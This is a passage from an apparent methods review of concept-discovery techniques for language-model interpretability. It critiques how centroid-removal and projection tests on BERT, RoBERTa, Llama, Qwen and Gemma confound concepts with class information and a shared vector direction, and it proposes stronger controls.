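| Toxic comments | 91.6% | 51.8% | 91.9% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Natural language inference | 87.7% | 82.1% | 88.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The team conclude that the concept is crucial to the model's decisions. They suggest the effect on inference was smaller because the relevant information is spread across several concepts.

The first two results have a less interesting explanation. If *h* belongs to the cluster whose average is *v*, subtracting *v* may leave very little. A classifier that receives a vector near zero would tend to give every text the same label, which is wrong about half the time in a balanced two-class task. The random control doesn't rule this out. A random vector moves *h* just as far, but in 768 dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to *h*, so the original information remains. This explanation doesn't fit the inference results,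 because giving every example the same label would change about two-thirds of the predictions in a balanced three-class task.

### Clusters that reflect the predicted class

The last layer is also a poor place to test whether a specific concept matters. Of RoBERTa's 400 last-layer clusters for film reviews, 254 were negative and 126 positive, meaning at least 90% of their tokens came from reviews with that label. Only 20 were mixed, compared with 355 at the embedding layer. The most important token belonged to a cluster of the predicted class more than 99% of the time.

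The LACOAT team treats this match as evidence that the method selects the right tokens. But fine-tuning trains the last layer to separate the classes, so its classification vectors should cluster by predicted class whatever else they encode. Removing the centroid of a positive cluster therefore removes information about the class along with any narrower theme. Even if every review in the cluster praises the actors, a changed prediction doesn't show that the model relied on that praise.

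### The direction that centroids share

Centroids also contain the direction that a model's vectors largely share. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes 2018 work by Mu and Viswanath that linked such a direction in word vectors to word frequency rather than meaning. Removing a centroid also removes this direction, which can damage the model's predictions for reasons that have little to do with the concept.

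Suppose that the first number in every vector is about 10, and that the second is positive for good reviews and negative for bad ones. A good review has the vector *h* = (10, 1), and the centroid of its cluster is *v* = (10, 2). Removing the projection of *h* onto *v* leaves about (0.2, −1.0), so a classifier that uses the second number now labels the review bad. In the same way, a bad review at (10, −1) whose centroid is (10, −2) is now labeled good. The method reverses the sentiment instead of erasing it, because removing the large part that all the vectors share also subtracts about twice as much sentiment as *h* contained.

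In this example, projection removes about 99% of the squared length of *h*. Projecting out a random direction in 768 dimensions would remove about 0.13% on average. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) explains that a random-direction control accounts for the number of directions removed but not for how much of the vector lies along them.

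A better test would first subtract the overall average, here (10, 0), from both *h* and *v*, giving (0, 1) and (0, 2). Removing the part of *h* that lies along *v* then leaves (0, 0). Adding the average back gives (10, 0), an ordinary vector with no sentiment.

### Comparing VQLC, K-means and LACOAT

In 2026, Yu and colleagues used projection at the last layer to compare concepts from VQLC, K-means and LACOAT. BERT and RoBERTa had been fine-tuned for each task, while Llama and Qwen answered prompts without fine-tuning. The figures are changes in the model's confidence:

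| Model | Method | AG News topics | Film reviews | Jigsaw toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | VQLC | 0.749 | 0.495 | 0.479 |
| | K-means | 0.504 | 0.508 | 0.482 |
| | LACOAT | 0.748 | 0.502 | 0.480 |
| RoBERTa | VQLC | 0.726 | 0.493 | 0.466 |
| | K-means | 0.718 | 0.499 | 0.483 |
| | LACOAT | 0.722 | 0.484 | 0.481 |
| Llama | VQLC | 0.028 | 0.060 | 0.123 |
| | K-means | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.050 |
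| | LACOAT | 0.026 | 0.041 | 0.080 |
| Qwen | VQLC | 0.195 | 0.090 | 0.168 |
| | K-means | 0.203 | 0.063 | 0.157 |
| | LACOAT | 0.196 | 0.063 | 0.167 |

VQLC had the largest effect in 7 of the 12 combinations. Its average effect was 0.339, compared with 0.333 for LACOAT and 0.308 for K-means. About two-thirds of its lead over K-means came from BERT on news.

The results for BERT and RoBERTa are weak evidence about which method is best. A model that goes from near certainty to an even guess loses about 0.75 in confidence when there are four classes, as in AG News, and 0.5 when there are two. Nearly all the figures for these models are close to those values. Removing almost any centroid may therefore be enough to leave the model guessing, which would make the methods hard to tell apart.

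The gaps between methods are clearer in Llama, but its labels could change even when its confidence barely did. On AG News, all three methods changed about 35% of its labels while changing its confidence by 0.03 or less. Perhaps Llama gave several labels similar probabilities, so a small shift could change which label was most probable. K-means changed confidence on this task by just over a third as much as VQLC did, though both changed nearly the same share of labels.

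VQLC's concept vector is also an average of its encoder's outputs, not of the model's vectors. The team designed the encoder to keep its outputs close to the original space, but the training loss doesn't ensure this, so the direction they removed may differ from the one the tokens share in the model. The team doesn't report removing a random direction as a control for this comparison.

### Rankings by other language models

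The same team used Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek as judges to rank the three methods on 50 examples for each combination of model and dataset. The judges received the text, the prediction, and either up to ten words or five sentences from each concept. The team took the majority rank and dropped examples where no two judges agreed.

No method ranked first in every case, and the rankings often differed from the results of the removal tests. For Llama on AG News, K-means had an average rank of 1.19 (1 is best), against 1.91 for LACOAT and 2.08 for VQLC, but removing its concepts had the smallest effect on confidence. Removing VQLC's concepts had the largest effect on Llama in all three tasks, yet VQLC never ranked first. The judges agreed poorly on Llama and AG News (0.30, where 1 is full agreement), so that ranking is uncertain. Even so, an explanation can suit a text well without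 identifying what the model used.

The prompt template also includes a field for each method's name, so the judges could have recognised the methods unless the team used neutral labels.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Yu and colleagues compared VQLC with sparse autoencoders in two ways. They grouped tokens by their strongest feature and projected out each group's average vector, as they did with clusters. They also switched features off directly by setting them to zero and decoding the result. The figures are changes in confidence, for a newer Qwen model than the one above and for Google's Gemma 3:

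| Model and text | VQLC | Average of tokens with the same strongest feature | Strongest feature off | Five strongest features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, news | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.030 | 0.207 |
| Qwen, film reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.062 |
| Qwen, toxic comments | 0.304 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.327 |
| Gemma, news | 0.180 | 0.021 | 0.197 | 0.229 |
| Gemma, film reviews | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
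| Gemma, toxic comments | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.039 | 0.024 |

VQLC usually had the larger effect. The exceptions were Gemma on news, where switching off even one feature had a larger effect, and Qwen on toxic comments, where switching off five had a slightly larger one. For Qwen on toxic comments, VQLC still changed 57% of labels, compared with 28% for the five features.

The comparison with grouped tokens is some evidence that the shared direction isn't a complete explanation. The group averages should also contain that direction, yet removing them had little effect in most cases. Switching off features is harder to compare with VQLC. A centroid can include almost everything in a vector, while a feature is meant to isolate one part, so a larger effect may only mean that the method removed more.

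### The cross-layer codebook

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* tests a codebook that links two layers. For each text, the team found the most important token and projected the direction of that token's code out of the whole text's lower-layer vector. For Llama and Qwen, that vector was the average over all tokens. They then gave the altered vector to a small classifier they had trained on unaltered vectors.

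This test measures whether the classifier depends on the concept. The altered vector never passes through the language model's remaining layers, so the test can't show that the model uses the concept.

Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the cross-layer codebook lowered accuracy the most in five, LACOAT's clusters in three, a single-layer codebook in two, and each of two kinds of sparse autoencoder in one. The autoencoders had almost no effect on Llama and Qwen, but the single-layer autoencoder had the largest effect on BERT with the news dataset, lowering accuracy by 64%, compared with 13% for the cross-layer codebook.

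The team ran two controls, removing either a random direction or a code that belonged to other tokens. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent:

| Model and text | Unaltered | Random direction removed | Another code removed | Token's own code removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 88 | 82 | 62 | 6 |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | 91 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| RoBERTa, news | 73 | 69 | 29 | 10 |
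| BERT, film reviews | 82 | 82 | 78 | 53 |
| BERT, toxic comments | 90 | 90 | 86 | 74 |
| BERT, news | 75 | 74 | 74 | 65 |
| Qwen, film reviews | 87 | 88 | 71 | 61 |
| Qwen, toxic comments | 83 | 84 | 65 | 58 |
| Qwen, news | 89 | 89 | 71 | 75 |

The most striking result is the 6% accuracy for RoBERTa on film reviews. If projection had erased the sentiment, the classifier would have been right about half the time. Instead, it nearly always gave the opposite answer, so the altered vectors still contained the sentiment in reverse. A large shared direction would produce this effect, as in the two-dimensional example.

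Removing a different code often did a lot of damage too. For Qwen on toxic comments, it lost 18 points, compared with 25 for removing the token's own code, and on news it did more damage than removing the token's own code. The token's own code had the larger effect in the other eight cases, which the team take as evidence that the damage is specific to the concept. However, they favoured distant codes as alternatives, and those would often belong to a different class. A stricter control would use another code from the same class, such as one for praise of the plot in place of one for praise of the actors.

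In a separate study, 14 people guessed the model's predictions for 19 film reviews from word clouds alone. Their guesses matched the predictions 78% of the time when the word clouds came from the cross-layer codebook and 54% when they came from LACOAT's clusters. The codebook's concepts conveyed the predicted class better, but this doesn't show that they caused the prediction.

### Which controls would settle the question

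The main removal tests used different controls, and none removed the shared direction by itself:

| Study | Method | Random direction | Another concept | Shared direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 2024 | subtraction at the last layer | yes | no | no |
| Yu and colleagues, 2026 | projection at the last layer | no | no | no |
| *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery* | projection at a lower layer, tested on a separate classifier | yes | yes | no |

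Sharma and colleagues report no removal test for their code clusters, and Specht and colleagues used their density-based concepts only to compare models.

A stronger test could remove a concept's direction from the model and compare the effect with that of removing a random direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this with a direction linked to derailed responses. Removing it reduced the number of derailed responses from 21 to 9 in one set of 50 and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23, even though it changed the wording of most responses. The study intervened at all 80 layers because later layers can restore a direction removed from only one.

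Researchers can also add a direction instead of removing it. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), pushing Qwen's vectors from English towards Chinese produced text with 99.4% Chinese characters, while a random push of the same size produced 2.7%. Researchers could test clusters in a similar way by adding the difference between two centroids. Subtracting one centroid from the other cancels the direction they share. They could then check whether the model's output changes as expected from the cluster's name.

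A removal test can also miss a concept that the model uses. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) explains that a vector may contain two copies of the same information. If the model uses one copy and the researcher removes the other, the prediction stays the same. The small changes in Llama's confidence are therefore weak evidence that it does not use the removed concepts.
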